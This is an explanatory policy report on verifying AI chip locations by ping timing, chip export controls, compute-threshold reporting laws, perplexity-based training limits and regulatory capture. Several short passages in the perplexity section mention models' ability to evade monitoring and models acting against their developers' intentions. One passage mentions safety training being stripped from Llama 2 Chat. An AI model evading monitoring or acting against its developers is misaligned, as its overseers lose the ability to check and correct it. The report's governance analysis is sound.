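Ping-based location verification measures how long a message takes to reach a chip and come back. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer in a known place, sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server records the delay. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far it can be from the server, because no signal travels faster than light.

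In optical fibre, light covers about 200 km in a millisecond. The message has to go out and back, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the distance *d* in kilometres is at most

*d* = 200 × *t*/2 = 100*t*

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in mainland China, since even the island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km away. This would be true even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, because the limit would then be 1,500 km.

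Cable detours, waiting time in network equipment and the time the chip takes to sign its reply can only make a chip look farther away than it is. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is close to the server, but a slow one proves very little, because the chip could be in China or in Singapore on a congested connection. It therefore makes sense to use the method to let an owner prove that a chip is where it should be. With several servers, each delay gives a circle on the map around that server, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

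*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, makes a similar distinction. It describes locating a chip anywhere on Earth as a problem with several unsolved parts, but considers it worth checking as soon as possible that chips are not in a forbidden country. It estimates the precision of delay-based methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 km. GPS can be accurate to a few metres, but it is cheap to falsify and its signals may not reach inside a data centre. Ping-based checks are much harder to fool, though according to the study, well-equipped adversaries could probably still do it.

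A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it or for what. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a server in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The server's reply time would be the same in either case.

### Measurements on real chips

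In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) tested location checks on AI chips they rented from cloud providers. They timed connections between the rented machines and public landmarks around the world, then checked whether the results fitted the provider's stated location or any of 11 false ones.

| Machine | Landmarks that responded | Tightest distance limit | Result |
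| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A server in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | 9 of 11 false locations ruled out |
| Nvidia V100 | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km of the stated site, all 11 ruled out |
| Nvidia B200 | 169 | 79 km | Within 44 km of the stated site, all 11 ruled out |

The results differ mainly because the nearest landmark was closer in some tests than in others. The B200's nearest landmark recorded a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which by the formula above puts the chip within 79 km of it. In the Sofia test, the delays ruled out New York and Mumbai but not Reykjavik. One of the 169 landmarks in the B200 test gave a physically impossible reading, apparently because its operator had registered the wrong location. An enforcement agency would need to run its own landmarks or check other people's.

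These results are encouraging, but the test was small and nobody tried to mislead the researchers. Alpay and Alpay say the method suits cooperative operators and is not tamper-proof. They also timed the machine's network connection rather than a reply signed inside the chip. To tie the result to a particular chip, they used tiny differences in how quickly its parts reach its memory. This "fingerprint" barely changed in six hours of heavy use. It also told two chips apart every time, but they were different models, which are easier to distinguish than two chips of the same model. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose using such fingerprints instead of secret keys, which could leak, and report up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests.

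Nvidia's location checks operate on a much larger scale. The company's optional software works out which country a chip is in from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. The tool, called Fleet Intelligence, now covers more than 100,000 chips, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is about one in 200 of the world's advanced AI chips.

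On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require its Fleet Intelligence tool at neoclouds outside the United States, the kind of company that Megaspeed was. The software is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), and customers can use it to prove a chip's identity and location when BIS audits them. Nvidia gave no start date and did not say what happens to a neocloud that refuses. The signed reports that the tool relies on reportedly work only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, which would exclude every H100.

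The most useful output of such a system may be the list of chips that don't reply. Megaspeed reportedly imported 136,000 chips. If an honest company of that size had 3 per cent of its chips switched off or broken at any time, about 4,000 would not reply. The 50,000 that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed's sites would have stood out long before prosecutors named the company, even if some of them were legitimately in storage.

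Chips sitting uninstalled in warehouses or on ships cannot respond to a location check. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relays a Reuters report that American officials have used a much older technique for chips in transit, hiding tracking devices in selected shipments they considered likely to be diverted to China.

### Pings compared with inspections

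In the CSET study, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen assessed methods of checking a chip's location against four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. They reviewed physical inspections, inspections by mail and video, inventory software, and electronic location by GPS, nearby networks or pings. Feldgoise told Tavenner in an interview that only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

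A second assessment, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), rated methods that an agency could introduce within about a year. It agrees with the first on the best two methods but not on all the others. One of the methods it rated is a short-notice request to send a randomly chosen chip back for checking, which looks very similar to CSET's inspection by mail.

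| Method | Meets all four CSET criteria | Effectiveness according to Avellar and Grunewald |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical inspection | Yes | High |
| Pings | Yes | High |
| Sending chips in for inspection | No | High |
| Video inspection | No | Medium |
| Inventory software | No | Not rated |
| GPS or nearby networks | No | Not rated |
| Tracing export documents | Not among the methods reviewed | Low |

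CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what pings and physical inspections would cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. This is probably because pinging one more chip costs almost nothing once the servers and software exist, while every inspection requires staff and travel.

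A result that holds in 10 million scenarios doesn't depend on one particular assumption about costs. But all the scenarios come from the same model, so a mistake in how it represents smugglers would affect them all. The result is also only a comparison, so pings could perform better and still miss most smuggled chips. Feldgoise said that pings have "serious limitations" and that the amount of smuggling they would deter is unknowable. CSET recommends that BIS at first accept any method that meets the four criteria, with physical inspections as a supplement to pings, especially for following up leads.

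Pings can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to CSET figures reported by Voltgrid News. That is enough to tell Singapore from China, but not from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, just across a narrow strait. Pings also can't distinguish a declared data centre from an undeclared one a few streets away. This precision is adequate for export controls, which mostly depend on the country a chip is in. An international agreement that limits what happens at particular sites would need inspectors, or some other way of establishing which building each chip is in.

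### What inspectors add, and why nobody should expect them

Avellar and Grunewald propose running ping checks continuously, adding occasional video checks, and saving visits for risky exports and cases where something looks wrong. A visitor can determine which building the chips are in, read serial numbers on a random sample, and examine older chips that cannot sign a reply.

Inspectors can also be deceived. The alleged Supermicro scheme used dummy servers with copied labels, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check the identity of everyone they meet against names supplied in advance, test whether the equipment works, and look for signs of tampering with the labels. Ping checks would have been particularly useful here, because a non-working replica has no key to sign a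 reply.

Setting up the dummies also required advance warning. An owner who knows the date of an inspection can arrange what the inspectors will see.

Suppose an agency is responsible for 200 sites abroad and can make 20 visits a year. If it picks sites at random and gives no notice, a site with missing chips has a 10 per cent chance of a visit each year and about a 27 per cent chance over three years (1 − 0.9³). If owners know the schedule, the same 20 visits might find nothing. But if ping checks narrow the 200 sites to 20 suspicious ones, the agency can visit all of them in a year. Ping checks and inspections are therefore more useful together than CSET's head-to-head comparison might suggest.

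Inspectors also need to know what they should find. BIS holds licence applications and export filings, but these show cumulative shipments rather than what should be in a building today. Only foreign data centres in a special approval programme have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending these requirements to others. They also want accredited private auditors to carry out some of the inspections, but no accreditation system exists yet. Surprise inspections are harder to carry out abroad because American officials depend on the host country. BIS could partly avoid this problem by making sales conditional on inspections by the exporter.

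### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill would require advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, and would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use. A House committee passed a revised version in March 2026.

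Under the revised bill, a mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, and periodic on-site audits or inventories also count. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the main options as facility inspections, company statements and pings. Accounts differ on who would choose the mechanism. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* praises the bill for leaving the decision to companies, while Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, reads the committee's text as leaving it to the Commerce Department.

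The most important choice in the bill is whether to rely on a company's own statements about its chips or to check them with pings or surprise visits. False documents can already get past the current system, so company statements would add little to it, while pings or surprise visits would add a lot.

The word "periodic" is a weakness too. Rehman, who acknowledges having no legal training, points out that it doesn't require inspections to be random or at short notice, which leaves time to move things before the inspectors arrive. The objection is sound, but the wording also allows unannounced visits, so the Commerce Department could fix this in its own rules.

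The March version gives the department up to one year after the bill becomes law to require the mechanisms, longer than the 2025 version allowed. The mechanisms must enable "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques feasible on the day the law takes effect. A company could argue at length about what was practicable on that day.

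As of 9 December 2026, the Act was close to becoming law. Congressional negotiators had put it into the annual defence bill, along with two other bills on chip exports, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, and released the text on 8 December. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the defence bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee the next day and then to both chambers for a final vote. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the export controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). If the president signs the bill in December and the one-year deadline survives, exporters might not have to comply until December 2027.

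Even then, most of the world's AI computing power would be outside the system. The Act applies to chips sent to foreign countries or changing hands there, but most AI chips are in the United States, and Huawei's are beyond the law's reach. Chips already abroad would apparently also be exempt if they stay where they are. The Act targets smuggling, and a government that wanted a worldwide chip registry would have to build most of it separately.

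### Security, cost and trust

Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the most detailed case against pings in *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026). The paper is mainly about the part of the chip that would sign the replies, a sealed-off area called a trusted execution environment. This area is meant to protect data even when the rest of the computer is compromised. Dalton argues that connecting it to the network would give attackers a new way in and defeat that purpose. The landmark servers would be a second target, with a network path to every tracked chip. CSET estimates that a global system would need between 39 and 500 of these servers.

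CSET considered putting the signing function in ordinary software, firmware or new hardware. Software is the cheapest and least secure option. New hardware is the most secure but does not help with chips already in use. CSET recommends firmware as a compromise, but Dalton dismisses it as the least bad of the three. He adds that some chips under export control have no trusted execution environment.

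Supporters mostly address a different worry, that the government would spy on customers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that the software would confirm only a chip's approximate region, without revealing the models, data or computations on it. It adds that companies like Nvidia already collect far more intrusive operational data. These are good answers about privacy, but they don't settle what an attacker could do with a flaw in the firmware. A better reply to Dalton is that the bill is flexible. If the Commerce Department allows it, a customer with very sensitive work could accept on-site audits instead of pings while independent experts test the firmware.

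The critics' argument that location checks are impractical has weakened. In May 2025 Tech Policy Press called real-time tracking "simply not feasible at scale" and said that useful results would require vast infrastructure. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, was still calling the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". Since then Nvidia has extended its own tool to 100,000 chips. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, has since told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff privately said they could meet its requirements, according to Newsroom America. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

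IAPS estimated that a software-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That seems low for a worldwide network that has to withstand attacks, but even a hundred times as much would be less than 4 per cent of the $2.5 billion that one buyer in the Supermicro case allegedly spent on servers.

CSIS asks whether foreign customers would still trust American technology with such controls built in, and whether the controls can replace ordinary enforcement. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund thinks location checks would help American exports by letting BIS safely approve more sales. Without them, it argues, BIS must either restrict sales broadly, which pushes buyers towards Chinese suppliers, or approve more sales and accept more smuggling.

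Both predictions are about how customers will behave, and neither side has much evidence. Nvidia's new requirement should provide some once it takes effect, because neoclouds outside the United States will have to decide whether they want Nvidia's chips enough to let its software show where the chips are.

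## Reporting laws and their compute thresholds

A location check can show which country a chip is in, but not what its user is doing with it. The simplest way to find out is to ask, and since 2023 several governments have written rules that require AI developers or cloud companies to report their work, usually once it passes a compute threshold.

### The American order of 2023

President Joe Biden signed the first of these rules, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. Companies training or planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, their protection of the model against theft, and the results of their own safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing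 power, whatever they used it for.

The cluster test, as Data Center Dynamics quoted it, covered machines "physically co-located in a single data center" that had links faster than 100 gigabits a second and were theoretically capable of 10²⁰ operations a second together. That is about 100,000 H100s at 990 trillion operations a second each, or about 50,000 if one counts simpler 8-bit operations, which an H100 does twice as fast. The order didn't specify which kind to count. On either reading, a developer could do a 10²⁶ FLOP run on a cluster too small to report, since around 29,000 H100s can finish one in 100 days. Officials would have heard about such a run from the developer but not from the cluster's owner, so they would have had no second report to compare with the first.

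In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department was using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel developers to report. The reports were confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how useful they were. In September 2024 BIS proposed collecting them quarterly and estimated that no more than 15 companies would have to file. It had not finished the rule when President Donald Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025. Four weeks later xAI released Grok 3, the first model that outside analysts estimated to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

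A later order, number 14409, directs federal agencies to coordinate in assessing how advanced models might be useful in cyber attack and defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### Checking who rents the chips

Biden's order also covered the foreign customers of American cloud companies. His message to Congress, U.S. *House Document 118-75*, describes extra record-keeping and reporting duties, which built on an anti-hacking order that Trump had signed in January 2021. The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal would require cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer and its ultimate owner, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with serious cyberattacks.

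The department had not adopted this rule either when Trump repealed Biden's order. The repeal removed the basis for reports on AI training but left the 2021 order in place, so the government could still require identity checks. These would be useful because only the cloud companies know who is renting their chips. But a cloud company mostly has to judge a customer by its documents, and Megaspeed's documents showed a Singaporean company.

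### Europe's lower threshold

The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will, but may argue that the model poses no such risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks they find, guard against theft and report serious incidents. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

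These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and restrict a model's sale in Europe or order its withdrawal. No other law discussed here gives an authority so much power to check a developer's claims about a model. But testing a finished model does not show how many FLOP were used to train it, so the Commission would probably have to check that figure against records from the developer or from whoever rented out the chips.

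### California and New York

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and uses the earlier American threshold of 10²⁶. Developers whose models exceed it must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and publish information about each new model. Those with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also publish a safety plan, follow it, and regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of any catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, covers similar companies but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect in January 2027.

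| Rule | Who reports | Independent check | Maximum penalty | Known use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US order, 2023–2025 | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP, owners of very large clusters | Officials could inspect records, but had no routine inspections | $10,000 and a year in prison | Developers reported from early 2024 |
| Proposed US cloud rule | Cloud companies with foreign customers | The Commerce Department could review identity checks | Fines, and 20 years in prison for wilful violations | None before the 2025 repeal |
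| EU AI Act | Developers above 10²⁵ FLOP | The Commission or its experts can test models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2026, no fines so far |
| California | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP | No outside audit required | $1 million per violation | A public complaint about OpenAI |
| New York | Large developers above 10²⁶ FLOP | A new state office will assess developers | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Not yet in force |

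In a February 2026 complaint, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's safety plan required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the plan required them only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods. The group could make this accusation only because the law obliges OpenAI to publish a plan and follow it, which is a real benefit. But OpenAI wrote the plan, including the ambiguous sentence about when the safeguards were required, and the group could not examine the model's safeguards from inside the company.

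The state penalties are very small for companies of this size. If a day's shutdown of Amazon's New Carlisle data centre costs its owners $19 million, as estimated above, California's maximum fine equals the cost of a shutdown of about 75 minutes. The European maximum would be much larger, at $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue. California's fine applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a start-up with rich investors and no sales could rent enough chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP without risking the fine.

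### What the thresholds leave out

Whether a model passes a threshold depends on which computation counts. Biden's order referred only to the computing power used to train a model. The AI Act's preamble includes everything meant to improve the model before its release, such as producing artificial training data and fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks). California's law names fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at tasks. Developers now use a large part of their training compute on these later stages, so this wording matters more every year. Without it, a company could report only the first stage and stay below the limit.

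The laws also count every operation equally, regardless of its numerical precision. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can do the same number of FLOP on an H100 in half the time. The legal count stays the same, but the run looks smaller to an inspector observing from outside.

Models derived from other models are harder to regulate. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, a third is about as much computing as 970 H100s can do in 100 days. Most companies that adapt a model use far less, so the rule spares thousands of small firms from paperwork. It would also exempt anyone who removed a model's safety training as cheaply as researchers did with Llama 2 Chat.

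Distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a large one, causes a similar problem. The European text counts the computation that produces the answers but apparently not the much larger run that trained the large model. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this by covering any model distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's.

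None of the thresholds counts inference after release. A model often solves harder problems when it works on each one for longer, so its abilities depend partly on how much computation its users give it. A developer can therefore report a training run accurately without telling the authority what the model can do with a thousand times the usual computation per question. Legislators could hardly fix this by counting inference towards the total, because a popular small model would eventually pass any threshold by answering millions of easy questions. A limit on computation per task would avoid this problem, but an authority could check it only by monitoring how customers use the model.

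The AI Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale, and models that exist solely for scientific research. These exemptions protect universities and ordinary experiments, but a company may use its most capable model internally for months before selling it. The notice required by the Act can still arrive before a release, because it is due within two weeks of the developer knowing that a model will pass the threshold. It is less clear how far the Commission could regulate a model that never leaves the company. California's law covers this situation better because its duties include risks from internal use. The AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, so a secret government project for those purposes would not have to report anything.

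### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese company that cannot import an advanced chip may be able to rent one in Malaysia or have a Malaysian subsidiary buy it. The United States has treated renting and buying through a subsidiary as separate problems.

Since November 2023 the United States has required exporters to obtain a licence to send advanced chips to any company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, wherever the company itself is. In January 2025 the Biden administration moved the part of the rule covering the most powerful chips into its new AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that system's new requirements, and exporters could reasonably wonder whether the older licence requirement still applied. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 mentioned in passing that officials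 would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned companies abroad, but doubts continued.

On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the 2023 requirement was still in force for these chips. Until further notice, legitimate data centres could keep using the chips they already had. In June, its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the statement covered servers and other products containing the chips.

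A BIS spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the guidance only clarified requirements "in place since 2023". Chris McGuire, the analyst who later examined Megaspeed, told a different story, arguing that BIS needed to issue it because it had not been enforcing some of its controls, according to Tom's Hardware. The outlet also relayed a claim that Chinese-owned subsidiaries had obtained hundreds of thousands of advanced chips this way. Both accounts can be true, since the duty may have existed on paper throughout while exporters who read the May 2025 announcement believed it had lapsed. If the claim about the number of chips is even roughly right, Chinese-owned companies may have obtained as much hardware because of a year of unclear drafting as smugglers supplied.

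The May statement did nothing about renting. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. It does not regulate the rental itself. Exporters and data centres must investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. The agency's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as stopping companies from getting around the limits on physical shipments.

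"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, which avoids the problem with 8-bit arithmetic. For an H100 it is about 990 × 16, or 15,840. The threshold is therefore

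12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 760 H100s.

In 100 days, 760 H100s can do about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of the European threshold of 10²⁵, which they would take just over a year to reach. So the rule covers much smaller operations than the reporting laws do. It also adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres that share work, so an operator can't avoid it merely by splitting a cluster between two buildings, as Biden's cluster test would have allowed. Unconnected data centres with different owners seem to count separately.

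The licence duty applies if the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use when it sends the chips, or if somebody later transfers them for such a use. The rule's effect therefore depends heavily on how well exporters and data centres investigate their customers. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's statements about whether these earlier arrangements were legal are contestable, so the first enforcement cases may end up in court.

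Breaking US export rules can lead to 20 years in prison, a far heavier penalty than any for failing to file a report under the state laws. The government also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. No public case has tested the rule, and companies can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

The new rule has two gaps. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, although the same chips can train a language model and a data centre's operator may have trouble telling the two uses apart. It also applies to exports, so it does not appear to cover a Chinese customer who rents chips inside the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power is. The unfinished cloud rule would have required American companies to identify that customer. The new rule also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule's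 controls on model weights, under which exporting a trained model could itself require a licence.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, the best-known critic of these thresholds, led the AI company Cohere's research lab when she wrote *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, and that governments had given little justification for choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Small models often outperform much larger ones, and developers also improve models with little extra compute, for example by using better data or letting a model use tools.

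One of her examples is Llama 3, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters (weights), which outperformed the older Falcon model with 180 billion. Parameters are not the same as compute, but a common approximation connects them:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × word fragments in the training data.

Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion fragments of text and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. Training therefore took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama 3 and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon, so Llama 3, the better model, used about a fifth as much compute. DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, is a more serious case for regulators. It uses 37 billion parameters for each fragment and was trained on 14.8 trillion fragments, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. A month later, DeepSeek turned it into R1, which roughly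 matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler replied in the same year, in *Training Compute Thresholds*, that a threshold should only be a first filter. They agreed that compute is too crude to decide what safety measures a model needs. But a developer can estimate it before training starts, an authority can check it fairly cheaply, and a threshold excludes the great majority of AI projects, which pose little risk. Officials can then look more closely at the few that remain by testing what the models can do.

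This is a good defence when a harmless model crosses the threshold, because its developer only loses some time on a report. It is much weaker when the filter misses a dangerous model, because officials never take a closer look at it. Hooker's examples are of this second kind, and DeepSeek's models even more so. The AI Act partly allows for this, since the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP after considering its abilities and number of users, but it first has to learn about the model from another source.

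Hooker proposed thresholds that change with the technology and an index that combines several measures of risk. The index might well predict danger better than compute, but it would be harder to check from outside. An authority can use a company's chips and power lines to roughly estimate how many FLOP the company could have used, but it has to get test scores from the company or from someone the company lets in.

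### Limits based on perplexity

Late in 2026 OpenAI proposed a limit based on how good a model is rather than how much computation went into it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. A model reads a passage one fragment, or token, at a time and gives a probability *p* to each token that actually comes next. Over *N* tokens, the average

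*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

is the log-perplexity, also known as the loss. Lower is better. At a loss of 0.69, the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of e^(−0.69), or about 50 per cent.

Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" once models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on "common limits" and not train beyond a limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, such as a successor to today's tools for reading a model's written reasoning (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

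On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, supported the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not set a first limit or say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

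Perplexity has one clear advantage over FLOP, which is that the loss falls when a better algorithm produces a stronger model from the same computation, while the FLOP count doesn't change. This could matter because the loss of OpenAI's models has recently been falling faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's own figures for models it had released since 2022, each tested on text from the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Crossing Pachocki's window from 0.70 to 0.68 would take 11 months at the old rate but about seven weeks at the new one, which leaves very little time to agree on what should happen next.

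The measurements may exaggerate the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that they do, but reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact and that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test text.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose one model splits a passage into 130 tokens with a loss of 0.70 each, and another splits it into 180 tokens with a loss of 0.51 each. Both losses total roughly 91, so the models predict the passage equally well, but the second would already be far beyond a limit of 0.68. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this part of the problem, but the companies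 would still have to agree on a test text that none of their models had seen in training.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but objected to loss as the basis for a limit. It measures only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. It misses whatever the model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his figures for four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's internal score for overall ability:

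| Models | Loss | Anthropic's ability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost equal | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. Similarly, Mowshowitz noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart, so this measure would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between.

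Kaplan also thinks a company could easily make its loss look worse by changing how it trains a model, without making the model weaker. If only pretraining were limited, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

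These objections are convincing against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed "perplexity and other measurements", so the two may disagree less than the exchange suggests. Kaplan would add three measures to loss: the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. An outside body could test for the first two if the company gave it the model. It would need to see how the company's researchers work to measure the third, and to trust that they were not withholding a better model.

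## Weak, captured and overpowerful monitoring bodies

Whichever measure of AI governments choose, an agency has to collect the figures, judge whether they are accurate and act when a company breaks the rules. The agency may be too small for that job or too close to the companies it oversees. If it is neither, people will reasonably ask what else it could do with its powers.

### What counts as capture

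The standard theory of regulatory capture comes from the economist George Stigler. In 1971 he argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves, and that governments design and run it mainly for those industries' benefit, for example by keeping out new competitors. He later advised looking at who gains and who loses from a rule to find its real purpose.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that this kind of reasoning finds capture far too easily, since almost any rule benefits somebody. Nobody thinks Huawei wrote the US export controls, for example, even though they shield it from its strongest foreign competitor in the Chinese market.

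Carpenter and Moss also distrust some of the evidence most often cited for capture. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president, advising him not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which supervised the railroads. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, though the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would increasingly take the railroads' view as it got older. Scholars have since quoted the letter as proof that the railroads had captured the commission, but it contains only a prediction, from a man who may have had an interest in the matter.

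Their own test has three parts. Anyone who alleges capture should:

1. define the public interest clearly enough that others could show the definition to be wrong;
2. show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
3. show that the industry deliberately pushed for this move, effectively enough to explain a good part of it.

The first part is hard because people disagree about the public interest. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one could infer it from the laws Congress has passed. For chip exports, the main law is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It is meant to restrict exports that would significantly help another country's military at the expense of American security, but it also requires officials to consider the effect on the US economy. An official who allows a sale partly for economic reasons is therefore not necessarily departing from the law.

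The test separates capture from several things that look like it. An agency with too few staff will miss violations, but that isn't capture unless companies lobbied to keep its budget small. A new government may believe that selling chips to a rival is safer than pushing the rival to make its own. A president may order an agency to change course for diplomatic reasons. Such an order is evidence of capture only if industry pressure largely explains it.

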